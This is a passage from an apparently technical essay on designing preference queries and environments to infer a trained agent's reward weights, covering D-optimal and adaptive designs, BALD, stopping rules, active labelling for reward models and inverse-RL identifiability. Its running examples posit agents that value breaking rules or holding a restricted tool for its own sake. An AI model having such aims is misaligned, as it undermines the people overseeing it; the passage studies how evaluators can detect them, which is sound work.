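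Their simulation is a hard test because the travellers made few mistakes, so a wrong guess about the value of time does more damage than it would with noisier travellers. Each dollar was worth one unit of utility, so a traveller would choose the cheaper of two otherwise equal journeys 95% of the time if it saved $3. A traveller who values time at $20 an hour is indifferent to paying $10 to save half an hour. For one who values it at $60 an hour, the half-hour is worth $30, so the utility difference is 20 and the answer provides almost no information.

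The best design overall was an orthogonal one (with uncorrelated attributes) from which Walker and colleagues had removed every query where one journey was both cheaper and faster. Removing these queries requires knowing only the signs of the weights, but with a trained agent, the investigator may be trying to find out those signs. If the investigator assumes that the agent dislikes breaking rules and drops every offer of fewer tasks and more broken rules, an agent that likes breaking them will be harder to detect. Walker and colleagues also found that getting unbiased estimates required keeping queries in which only one attribute differed, like A and B.

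Ferrini and Scarpa reached a similar conclusion in simulations based on a survey about rural landscapes. D-optimal designs were promising, especially Bayesian ones with an informative prior. But when prior information was poor and the choice model was in doubt, conventional designs developed for linear models were safer and gave less biased estimates.

### Updating between batches

The investigator can also ask some questions, estimate the weights from the answers, and use that estimate to choose the next questions. Walker and colleagues tested a version with one update, using the first 50 or 200 of 1,000 answers to estimate the weights and designing the remaining questions from that estimate. This helped when the true value of time was extreme, but at moderate values a single design based on a guess of zero did better. They concluded that two-stage designs were no more robust, though they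 ran each case only ten times and warned that the result may depend on how noisy the choices are.

Bliemer and Rose (2010), in *Serial Choice Conjoint Analysis for Estimating Discrete Choice Models*, updated the design after every respondent. Starting from a guess of zero, they obtained estimates as reliable as those from the best design built on the true weights. The two findings are compatible because later answers in a serial design can correct for unlucky early ones, which in a two-stage design would determine all the remaining questions. The main drawbacks they mention, the cost of automating the survey and the need to question people one after another, matter little to an investigator who queries a machine.

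Updating also helps when the options have no features, because the best comparisons then depend on the agent's ranking. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* applies the idea to exam scripts that markers compare in pairs. In simulations, adaptive pairing gave results similar to comparing every pair and used far fewer comparisons.

The investigator should allow for error in each answer when updating. Some adaptive questionnaires rule out all the weights that contradict an answer. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) point out that response errors then propagate, and propose a probabilistic version with a prior. The example agent accepts query B 12% of the time. Without this change, a single acceptance would rule out every negative value of θ₂, including the true one.

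A sequential procedure for a logit agent could run as follows:

1. Ask a starter set of queries whose feature differences span the feature space, each several times.
2. Fit the weights with a Gaussian prior. Approximate their covariance by Σ, the inverse of the prior's precision matrix plus M.
3. Score each permitted query by how much a batch of answers to it would improve the chosen criterion at the fitted weights.
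4. Ask the best queries, and a few random ones as a check on the model.
5. Refit the weights to all the answers so far.
6. Return to step 3 unless the budget has run out or a stopping rule applies.

*Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) uses much the same loop to decide which person to ask next for a full ranking of the options.

### Two rounds from a wrong guess

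Suppose the investigator wants to know how many extra tasks offset one broken rule for the agent, and guesses that the weights are (1, −1), which makes the answer one task. The prior is Gaussian, centred on this guess, with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. The permitted queries are A, B, C and an offer of one extra task for one extra broken rule, d = (1, 1), called the one-for-one offer. Under the guess, the agent would accept the one-for-one offer 50% of the time, but it actually accepts it only 27% of the time.

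The table gives the delta-method standard deviation of the price the investigator would predict for each query. The first column assumes 20 answers and the guessed weights. The second is calculated after round one and assumes 40 more answers.

| Query | Before round one | Before round two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| B | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| One-for-one | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.31 |

In round one, the investigator chooses the one-for-one offer and adds A because a single query cannot determine the weights of two features. The agent answers each query 20 times, accepting A 15 times and the one-for-one offer 5 times, close to the expected 14.6 and 5.4. The fitted weights are (0.91, −1.81), which give an exchange rate of 1.98 tasks per unit of the other feature, with a standard deviation of 0.72.

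Query C now looks balanced and has by far the best score in the table. In round two, the investigator asks it 40 times and the agent accepts 19 times. The fitted weights become (0.87, −1.82), and the price is 2.09 tasks with a standard deviation of 0.34.

An investigator who never updated the guess would have kept asking about the one-for-one offer. Those answers reveal only θ₁ + θ₂, so by the same calculation, no number of them could have brought the standard deviation below 0.43.

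### Information gain and disagreement

The scores above measure one quantity, but an investigator who wants to learn about all the weights can calculate how much an answer would reduce the entropy of the posterior distribution, on average. This average reduction is called the *expected information gain*. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) describes it as the dominant criterion for adaptive design in many fields. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that the approach has several names, including Bayesian adaptive design and Bayesian active learning.

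If the posterior is approximately Gaussian, the expected information gain leads back to D-optimality. The entropy of a Gaussian with covariance Σ is a constant plus ½ log det Σ. New answers with information M′ change the inverse covariance from Σ⁻¹ to Σ⁻¹ + M′, so the entropy falls by

½ log det(I + M′Σ).

Maximising this is the same as maximising the determinant of the total information, including the prior. For one answer to a two-option query, the gain is ½ log(1 + p(1 − p)dᵀΣd), where p(1 − p)dᵀΣd is the score from the equivalence theorem with Σ in place of M⁻¹. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, derive the general formula and point out that for models like logit it can be calculated without averaging over possible answers, because the curvature does not depend on them.

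Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, compute the same gain from the answers instead of the weights. If h(p) is the entropy of an answer with probability p, the gain is

h(average of p) − average of h(p),

where both averages run over the posterior distribution of the weights. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the part that would remain if the investigator knew the weights. The difference is large when plausible weights make confident but conflicting predictions, so they call the method *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD. An offer of two identical plans therefore scores zero.

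The two calculations agree when little uncertainty remains. If the utility difference θ·d has a small variance s² = dᵀΣd, then the variance of p is about [p(1 − p)]²s². The second derivative of h is −1/[p(1 − p)], so the difference between the two entropies is about ½p(1 − p)s². The Gaussian formula gives the same value for small s².

Before any answers in the example, the Gaussian formula gives 0.29 bits for the one-for-one offer, while the exact value is 0.22. After round one, it gives 0.075 bits for C, while the exact value is just under 0.07. Kirsch and Gal warn that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when data are scarce or the posterior has several peaks.

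BALD can handle several peaks. Suppose the investigator again thinks it equally likely that the agent values tasks or approval. Offering one more task and one point less approval gives one bit if the agent never errs. The logit agent accepts with probability 0.731 if it values tasks and 0.269 if it values approval, so its answer gives only 0.16 bits. Tripling the offer, to three more tasks and three points less approval, raises this to 0.72 bits.

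Scores for single queries do not add up across a batch, because the answers are partly redundant. With the prior from the example and the guess (1, −1), C has the highest information gain of the four permitted queries. According to the Gaussian formula, however, 20 answers to C would yield 2.18 bits, while ten each to B and C would yield 2.41. Kirsch and Gal show that a common simplification, which replaces the log determinant with a trace, ignores this redundancy. An investigator who used it would ask C all 20 times.

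Choosing the best query one step at a time can also miss queries that help only later. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) therefore trains a neural network to choose queries that maximise the total gain over the sequence. Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that the one-step rule can be nearly optimal, and for a logit model with a few weights it is much simpler than training a network.

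Maximising information about all the weights may not suit the investigator's purpose. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that D-optimality might be a poor choice for learning a ranking, because it also uses answers to refine utility estimates when their order is already clear. They instead divide the estimated utility difference between each pair of options by its standard deviation, and choose queries that raise the lowest ratio, which belongs to the pair whose order is least certain.

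### Standard errors after adaptive selection

Adaptive selection does not change the likelihood. The probability of the whole record is a product with two factors per round: the probability that the procedure chose this query given the earlier answers, and the probability of the answer given the query. Only the second factor depends on the weights, so the first has no effect on the maximum likelihood estimate or the posterior. The investigator can fit the answers as if the queries had been fixed in advance, but has to include every answer.

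Choosing queries based on earlier answers does change how the estimate behaves over repeated experiments, because the amount of data on each query then depends on the agent's random choices. Suppose the agent accepts query C with probability 0.5, and the investigator asks C a second time only if the agent refuses the first time. Half the time the agent accepts the first time, for an observed frequency of 1. A quarter of the time it refuses and then accepts, for a frequency of 0.5, and a quarter of the time it refuses twice, for a frequency of 0. The average observed frequency is therefore 0.625, higher than the true probability.

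Such biases fade as answers accumulate and the choice of queries stabilises. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) proves this for computerised tests that always pick the question with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of the examinee's ability. The maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true ability, and its distribution approaches a normal one. The usual standard errors are therefore justified in large samples, but the theorem gives no minimum sample size. The investigator can check them in a small experiment by running the whole procedure many times on simulated agents with weights close to the estimate and counting how often the confidence intervals contain the agents' true weights.

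Bliemer and Rose raise a different problem, which they call endogeneity bias. If a person has a lasting preference that the model leaves out, it affects the early answers and, through them, the choice of later questions, which are then correlated with the error in the model. Bliemer and Rose try to avoid this by changing the design only between respondents. An investigator studying one machine can't switch respondents, but can reserve part of the budget for queries fixed in advance and compare the estimates from those with the estimates from the adaptive queries. Bliemer and Rose similarly suggest an orthogonal design for the first few respondents.

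### When to stop

An ordinary 95% interval is meant for a number of answers chosen in advance. If the investigator follows the natural rule of checking the interval around the estimate after every answer and stopping once it is narrow enough, the chance that it excludes the true value can exceed 5%.

*On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing* (Kim, Ahn and Min, 2025) gives a stopping rule with a guarantee for a single unknown number. It considers a test in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the examinee's ability minus the question's difficulty. The same model applies to the utility lost when a rule is broken, −θ₂, if the investigator already knows that a task is worth one unit of utility. This loss then replaces ability, the number of tasks on offer replaces difficulty, and a refusal replaces a correct answer.

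An offer is most informative here when it is equally likely to be accepted or refused, so Kim and colleagues' method always offers the current estimate of the price, or the nearest permitted value. The new estimate is the price at which the expected number of refusals equals the observed number. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) builds on the same principle to test language models with fewer benchmark questions.

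To decide when to stop, the method compares the estimate with the values ε above and below it, where ε is the tolerated error. For each value, it adds up how much the predicted probabilities differ from the estimate's and subtracts a penalty for noise. It stops when the smaller of the two totals exceeds log(2/δ), where δ is the tolerated chance of being wrong.

The proof relies on a quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 and, at the true price, does not grow on average. By *Ville's inequality*, such a quantity has at most a δ/2 chance of ever reaching 2/δ. The method can stop with an estimate more than ε below the true price only if this quantity has reached 2/δ. A second quantity covers errors in the other direction. The chance of stopping with an error larger than ε is therefore at most δ, however often the investigator checks. This bound also holds for other ways of choosing the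 queries, so the investigator can mix in some random ones.

For small ε and δ, the number of questions needed is roughly 2 log(1/δ)/(Iε²), where I is the Fisher information in the best question. Kim and colleagues prove that no method satisfying mild consistency conditions can do better in this limit. In their simulations of a logit examinee with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the rule stopped after these average numbers of questions:

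| How the questions were chosen | Average number |
|---|---|
| Always the best question, known in advance | 785 |
| Fisher tracking | 792 |
| Random, within 1 of the true value | 849 |
| Always 1 away from the true value | 1,003 |

In this simple case, not knowing the answer in advance adds only about seven questions, but the guarantee requires many more. When Kim and colleagues instead fixed the number of questions at 400, Fisher tracking missed by more than 0.2 in only 4.8% of runs, so a fixed number would have achieved the same error rate with about half as many questions as the stopping rule. The stopping rule is useful mainly when the investigator cannot predict how many answers will be enough.

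Kim and colleagues' guarantee does not cover cases with several unknown weights. Fisher information is then a matrix, and they leave open which criterion the method should track. In the two-weight example, the investigator could fix the total number of questions in advance and use simulated agents to find out how accurate the estimate is likely to be.

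## Selecting queries from large pools for reward models

So far the options have had two or three features, and the investigator could list every query. The reward models used to train language models take their features from a neural network, which may produce dozens or thousands of them, none with a name like "broken rules". A few hundred prompts with ten responses each give tens of thousands of candidate pairs. Labels are expensive, so several research groups have used Fisher information to decide which pairs to label.

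In these experiments the labeller takes the agent's place. It picks one of two options, and the researchers infer its utility function from its choices. The labeller is often itself a model, because its answers are easy to collect and the researchers can look up its utilities afterwards. The mathematics is the same no matter who chooses, so an investigator can use these methods on a trained agent, as others have on language models.

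### Information in the last layer

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply D-optimality to the last layer of a reward model. A language model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A small network turns the embedding into 64 features x, and the last layer computes the utility θ·x. If we hold the earlier layers fixed, this is the logit model with a weighted sum of features, and a batch of pairs has the information matrix

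M = Σ p̂(1 − p̂) ddᵀ.

The true choice probabilities are unknown, so Shen and colleagues use the current reward model's predictions p̂ in their place. They retrain the whole network after every batch, which updates both the predictions and the features.

If a batch has fewer pairs than there are features, the determinant of M is zero whichever pairs it contains. A Gaussian prior with variance σ² on each weight solves this by adding 1/σ² to every diagonal entry of M. A *past-aware* version instead adds the information from all the pairs labelled so far. If earlier batches have measured one feature's weight precisely, this version uses fewer new labels on it, while the basic version covers that feature again in each batch. For a Gaussian posterior, the past-aware version also maximises the information gain that BALD is based on.

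### Replacing the search over batches

There are about 10³²⁸ ways to choose 125 pairs from 20,000, so a computer can't compare them all. Shen and colleagues give each pair a variable w, equal to 1 if the batch includes it and 0 if not, and let w take values in between. They then approximate the determinant by a linear function of these variables, using its slope at the point where the batch includes the whole pool. The slope for a pair is

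det(M) × p̂(1 − p̂) dᵀM⁻¹d,

where M is now the information in the whole pool. The factor det(M) is the same for every pair, so the method computes p̂(1 − p̂)dᵀM⁻¹d once for each pair and takes the pairs with the highest scores.

These scores ignore the other queries in the batch. Suppose the pool contains ten copies each of queries A, B and C, and the investigator wants a batch of ten. At the example agent's true weights, A scores 0.040, B scores 0.072 and C scores 0.088, so the shortcut selects C ten times and the determinant is zero. Greedy selection adds one query at a time and recalculates M after each. With a weak prior, it selects B and C five times each. This is the best possible batch, and its determinant is 2.6.

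Once M includes a prior, a pair adds less to the log determinant the more pairs the batch already contains. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase. With 64 features, updating all 20,000 scores after each choice takes about 1.3 million multiplications, so selecting a batch of 1,000 takes a few seconds. The shortcut should do less harm in a real pool than in this example, because real pairs are seldom exact copies, but there seems to be little reason to use it at this size.

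### Eight selection rules compared

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules, including these:

| Rule | Pairs it prefers |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | those that most increase det M |
| Past-aware D-optimal | the same, counting earlier labels |
| Design matrix | those that most increase det Σ ddᵀ, ignoring p̂ |
| Entropy | those with p̂ closest to one half |
| Maximum difference | those with the largest predicted utility difference |
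| BatchBALD | those whose answers jointly give the most information about the whole network |
| Coreset | those that best stand in for the full data set |

The responses came from three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and the prompts from two data sets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A stored reward model provided the labels and served as the ground truth. At each step, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 pairs of responses to the same prompt, and used each rule to select pairs from a random 20,000 of these. Batches ranged from 125 to 1,000 pairs, and each run used five random seeds. The researchers checked how well the trained reward model ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

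The two D-optimal rules ranked responses more accurately than the others for the same number of labels. Their results also varied much less between runs than those of the entropy, maximum-difference and BatchBALD rules. Shen and colleagues show the gains as learning curves and give no overall percentage. The D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches. This could be because the predictions were more up to date or because small batches contain less redundancy, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

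A small simulation with two-dimensional options suggests why the rules differ. The entropy rule chose pairs with nearly equal utilities, and the maximum-difference rule compared extreme options with many others. The D-optimal rule often compared one option with several others, which covered the space while keeping the answers uncertain.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Shen and colleagues also allowed pairs of responses to different prompts. The 5,000 responses at each step then form about 12.5 million pairs, and the researchers again drew 20,000 of them. The reward model learned faster under every rule, and the entropy rule improved most, but the D-optimal rules still performed best.

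Cross-prompt comparisons can also reveal any constant that the labeller adds to the value of every response to one prompt, which cancels out in comparisons within that prompt. But they make sense only if the labeller values responses to different prompts on one scale. A stored reward model scores every response, so it can label any pair. If it was trained on comparisons within prompts, as reward models usually are, its training never determined those constants, and some of its cross-prompt labels are arbitrary. Cross-prompt labels still helped the new reward model rank responses within a prompt, which is what the test measured. An investigator who asks an agent to choose between a plan for one project and a plan for another should first check that the agent's choices are consistent.

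### When only the order matters

Azari Soufiani and colleagues object that D-optimality uses queries on pairs whose order is already clear, and their objection applies to reward models too. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) propose a greedy rule for choosing pairs. For each pair, the rule subtracts the size of the estimated utility difference from the half-width of that difference's confidence interval, then picks the pair with the largest result.

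Suppose an agent has d features, each with its own query, and every weight is 1 except for one small weight ε. A rule that equalises the variances needs on the order of d/ε² answers to determine the sign of every weight. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε², because it stops querying the large weights early. Stopping early suits an investigator who wants to know whether an agent minds breaking rules at all, but not one who wants to know how many tasks it would give up to avoid breaking a rule.

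They tested the rules on people's recorded choices between chatbot responses, training only a linear layer on fixed features from Gemma 2. Over 50 runs, D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while the entropy rule started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun's rule was the most accurate throughout. It also did best when they used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, although some confidence intervals for its advantage there included zero.

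### Designs fixed in advance

Before Shen and colleagues, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, had designed queries for reward models without using the weights at all. In their setting, the labeller ranks a list of answers to one question. They describe list i by a matrix Aᵢ, whose columns are the feature differences between its answers, and choose the share πᵢ of each list to maximise

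log det Σᵢ πᵢAᵢAᵢᵀ.

They extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single vectors to such matrices. The design that maximises this determinant also minimises the largest prediction variance over the lists, under the simplification that every answer is equally noisy. The limit of K(K + 1)/2 different queries also applies to lists, so with 36 features, 666 lists are enough, however many are available.

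Mukherjee and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of two data sets and simulated the labeller with a logit model fitted to the real rankings. On the Nectar data, with 100 features, their design needed 150 rankings to match the best result its closest competitor reached with 500. On Anthropic's data, with 36 features, it needed 300 instead of 1,000. The simulated labeller follows the fitted model exactly, so these reductions depend on the model being right.

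Ignoring the factor p(1 − p) makes little difference here because Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the features and reward weights are small. Utility differences then never exceed 2, so p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25. Mukherjee and colleagues saw no benefit from an adaptive version for pairs. The design-matrix rule also ignores the predictions, but it did worse than D-optimality in Shen and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the utility differences there were larger.

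If the investigator can combine any options into a query, even listing the queries becomes impractical. Two thousand options form about 665 billion sets of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) builds the design with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts some of the shares towards the query with the steepest slope. The paper's version looks for that query in a new random sample at each step.

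### Generating the queries

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) generate queries instead of selecting them from a fixed pool. Their method, ED-PBRL, designs four policies, each of which writes a prompt for an image generator one phrase at a time. After each of six phrases, the labeller sees the four resulting images and picks a favourite.

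The method gives all four options a probability of 1/4, which is the same as guessing that the weights are zero. Searching over whole prompts would be infeasible, so ED-PBRL optimises how often each policy uses each phrase at each step. The criterion is concave in these frequencies. Each Frank-Wolfe step becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward for a phrase is the information it adds. Computing the design for about 5,000 phrases takes around ten minutes on one graphics processor.

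Schacht and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to choose images according to ten styles. After 50 rounds of six choices, the fitted weights predicted 60.4% of its held-out choices, compared with 51.1% for random prompts and 25% for guessing. The results varied widely between styles:

| Style | ED-PBRL | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk | 81.1% | 52.8% |
| Ancient | 71.7% | 48.9% |
| Noir | 47.2% | 51.7% |
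| Landscape | 51.1% | 61.7% |
| Forest | 45.0% | 67.8% |

ED-PBRL did better on the other five styles. However, each method was tested on held-out choices from its own prompts. ED-PBRL makes its options differ more, which may make the labeller's choices easier to predict, so part of the 9-point gap could come from easier questions. Simulations with known weights avoid this problem, and in them ED-PBRL also recovered the weights more accurately than random prompts did.

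### Picking the best of N

Developers often collect preferences by generating N responses, asking a labeller to pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows how N affects the fitted utilities.

In a simplified case where the labeller never errs and the rejected response is a separate random draw, the fitted utility of a response is the logarithm of how much more often it appears as the best of N than as a random draw. When there are many possible responses, this is close to a constant plus (N − 1) log F, where F is the share of responses that are no better than it. The fitted difference between a response at the 90th percentile and the median one is 1.76 for N = 4 and 8.82 for N = 16, although the labeller's preferences are the same. The ranking is correct, but the size of the differences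 depends on how the developers collected the data. An investigator who wants the weights themselves should fit the logit formula to the whole set of N options.

Wider margins make the order easier to learn, because it takes a larger estimation error to reverse it. But a larger N also leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss by *connectivity*. For any two reward functions, they divide the average squared disagreement on the training pairs by the average squared disagreement on the test pairs, and connectivity is the lowest such ratio. A connectivity of zero can mean that an unidentified direction affects the test pairs, and a value near zero can mean that the data barely constrain some direction. Margins grow in proportion to N, while the bounds on connectivity contain terms that shrink exponentially as N grows.

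In simulations with few comparisons, a large N gave more accurate results. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 was at least as good, and at 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. With real prompts and a stored reward model as the labeller, N = 2 never overtook larger values. In that setting, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 were as good as 8,192 with N = 2, but the N = 2 comparisons required generating half as many responses. A large N is therefore useful when labels are the main expense, and a small N is useful when most of the expense comes from generating responses.

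It also matters which responses the developers draw from. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when more of the other responses fall between them in quality. On a data set about harmful requests, adding lower-scoring responses improved accuracy most, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

### Objectives that the features leave out

Last-layer methods treat the features as fixed and complete. Suppose the 64 features capture tasks and broken rules but not the supervisor's approval. An offer that adds only approval then has a feature difference of zero, so it adds nothing to M, and selecting it would not increase the determinant that a D-optimal rule maximizes. The reward model predicts that the agent will accept half the time, while an agent with weights (0, −1, 1) accepts 73% of the time. The determinant grows and the standard errors shrink with each batch,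 but they describe only the weights of the features the network has.

A network can learn such features if approval equalled tasks minus broken rules in every early pair, because it could then predict the answers without representing approval separately. Retraining after each batch corrects this only if some new pairs break the pattern, and the selection rule is not designed to find them. The entropy rule gives this offer its highest score because the predicted probability is exactly one half, but it gives the same score to two plans that really are identical.

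Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative features. They suspect it works because the language model's embeddings already have a nearly linear relationship to what the labeller values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that no one has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks.

Two alternatives include uncertainty about the earlier layers. *ActiveDPO* (2025) replaces the last-layer features with the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's parameters, so a pair can be informative because it would change the features. It gives lower scores to pairs whose gradients resemble those already chosen. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tracks uncertainty about the whole network along a few directions, usually the main directions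 in which its parameters moved during a first round of training. On simulated control tasks, this method needed no more labels than four other Bayesian methods and ran much faster. But if the first round of training did not separate approval from tasks and rules, those directions may not separate them either.

An investigator can check for missing features by reserving some queries for pairs of options whose last-layer features are nearly identical but whose descriptions or original embeddings differ. If the agent consistently prefers one option in such a pair, the features are missing something it responds to. This check works only if the investigator has included options in the pool that differ in what the features miss.

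## Agents that plan ahead, and changing their environment

In the queries so far, the agent's pick had no effect on what it could do afterwards. A planning agent also considers what each action makes possible later. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a). A reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The *Q-value* of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

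Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the highest Q-value in state s′. A planning logit agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Its choices therefore reveal differences in long-run value, and the investigator has to work back from these to the reward. β is again 1 unless stated otherwise.

Suppose an agent sometimes has access to a restricted tool. Without access, it can wait or request access, and every request succeeds. With access, it can work or hand it back. The agent loses 1 for each request, gains 2 for each step of work, and gets nothing for the other two actions. With γ = 0.5, working forever is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. A request is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and waiting a step before requesting is worth 0.5. The agent therefore requests access with probability 0.622 and works with probability 0.971 once it has access.

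This agent plans as if it will make no mistakes later. Another common model accounts for the agent's future randomness by replacing the maximum in V with (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this model separately, economists by adding Gumbel noise to the reward at every step and machine-learning researchers by giving the agent a bonus for entropy. With the same rewards, this second agent would request access with probability 0.556. The identifiability results below hold for both models, and the numerical examples use the agent that ignores its future mistakes.

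### Potential shaping

Now take an agent that gets nothing from work. It gains 1 for requesting access and loses 4 for handing it back.

| Action | Reward if it values work | Reward if it values access | Q-value if it values work | Q-value if it values access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Request access | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hand access back | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

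For each agent, the Q-values differ by 0.5 without access and by 3.5 with access. The two agents therefore have the same choice probabilities, even though one wants the tool for its work and the other wants access for its own sake.

The second set of rewards comes from the first by *potential shaping*. Choose any function h of the state, called a potential, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a plan that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

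[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + … = −h(s₀),

because each h after the first appears twice with opposite signs. Every plan that starts in s₀ changes by the same amount, so all the Q-values in a state s fall by h(s). This cancels in the logit formula, like any constant added to every option in a query. In the table, h is 0 without access and 4 with it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards R(s, a) that fit an agent with an entropy bonus. If π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, they are

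R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward function, and v is then the agent's value function. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the choice probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n numbers remain free. In the example, two log odds have to determine four rewards. One of the two unidentified directions adds the same constant to every reward, as in one-shot choices, and the other exchanges the value of work for the value of access.

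### Rewards that depend on the next state

A reward can also depend on the state an action leads to. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that for a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β, γ and transition probabilities, the choice probabilities determine the reward R(s, a, s′) up to exactly two transformations, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for different next states without changing their average weighted by the transition probabilities.

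For example, if half of all requests succeeded, an agent that loses 1 for every request would behave like an agent that gains 3 when a request succeeds and loses 5 when it fails, because both expect −1 per request. If an outcome never occurs, its reward can take any value without changing the agent's behavior.

Neither transformation matters to an investigator who only wants to predict the agent's choices in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity is also harmless to someone who uses the fitted reward to compute an optimal policy there. In a new environment, potential shaping alone remains harmless if γ stays the same, because the cancellation does not depend on the transition probabilities. Redistribution can cause errors there because it can change the expected rewards. If 90% of requests succeeded instead of half, the first agent would still expect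 −1 from a request, while the second would expect 2.2.

The agent that values access has a reward of 1 that could belong to making a request or to gaining access. As long as every request succeeds, its choices don't reveal which. In a new environment that refuses every request, the agent makes requests with probability 0.731 if the 1 belongs to the request itself. If the rewards instead depend on the potential of the state it actually reaches, a refused request has a reward of −1, and the probability is 0.269, the same as for the agent that values work.

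Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Wherever the transition probabilities change, one can choose any expected rewards for the new environment, and some reward function will produce them while fitting all the old choices. The theorem describes a worst case and requires that the reward be allowed to depend on the next state. If the investigator rules out that dependence, redistribution disappears, but potential shaping is no longer harmless. A shaped reward for a state and an action must then average h(s′) over the old transition probabilities, so it carries those probabilities into the new environment.

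### The environment as a query

An investigator who can change the environment can use the environment as a query. From here on, rewards depend only on the state and the action. When the environment refuses every request, waiting and requesting lead to the same state, so their expected future rewards cancel. The log odds then equal the difference in immediate reward, which is −1 for the agent that values work and 1 for the agent that values access.

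Telling the agent that its next action is the last has the same effect, if the agent believes it and receives no reward for the state it ends in. Cao and colleagues prove that with a known deadline, one environment can be enough to identify a reward that doesn't change over time, up to an added constant. Their result holds if the agent can reach every state by its last decision and its possible action sequences differ enough in how much time they spend in each state. In the example, two steps are enough if the agent starts without access.

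The first result on designing environments for this purpose concerned agents that never err. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the investigator can choose any transition probabilities. Their method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Where it settles reveals which state has the higher reward. One environment can test half as many pairs as there are states, so a knockout tournament finds the best state, and another finds the worst.
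2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. Binary search on α finds the point of indifference, for all the states at once.

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001 on a scale from worst to best, about 30 are enough. Observing the agent in these environments identifies the reward except for its zero point and unit, which no experiment on an errorless agent can reveal.

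In practice, investigators can rarely choose transition probabilities so freely. Amin and Singh also tested a version in which the investigator can only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. With a single maze, the average error in the worst-estimated square was more than 5 for every combination of maze and fitting settings they tried.

A logit agent's choice probabilities show how much it prefers one action to another, so identifying its reward can take far fewer environments. Cao and colleagues consider an agent, or two agents with the same reward, acting in two environments. For each environment, their formula expresses the reward in terms of a separate unknown function v. With n states and k actions, setting the two expressions equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. If these equations determine v up to a constant, they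 also determine the reward up to a constant. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities or only in their discount factors.

### A rank test for two environments

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) turns this condition into a test that a designer can run before observing any choices. The test uses a matrix with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each state in each environment. Within each environment's columns, the entry in row (s, a) and column s′ is −γT(s′|s, a), plus 1 if s′ = s. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1.

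For the tool example, let environment 1 grant every request and environment 2 refuse every request. The matrix is:

| Action | No access, env. 1 | Access, env. 1 | No access, env. 2 | Access, env. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
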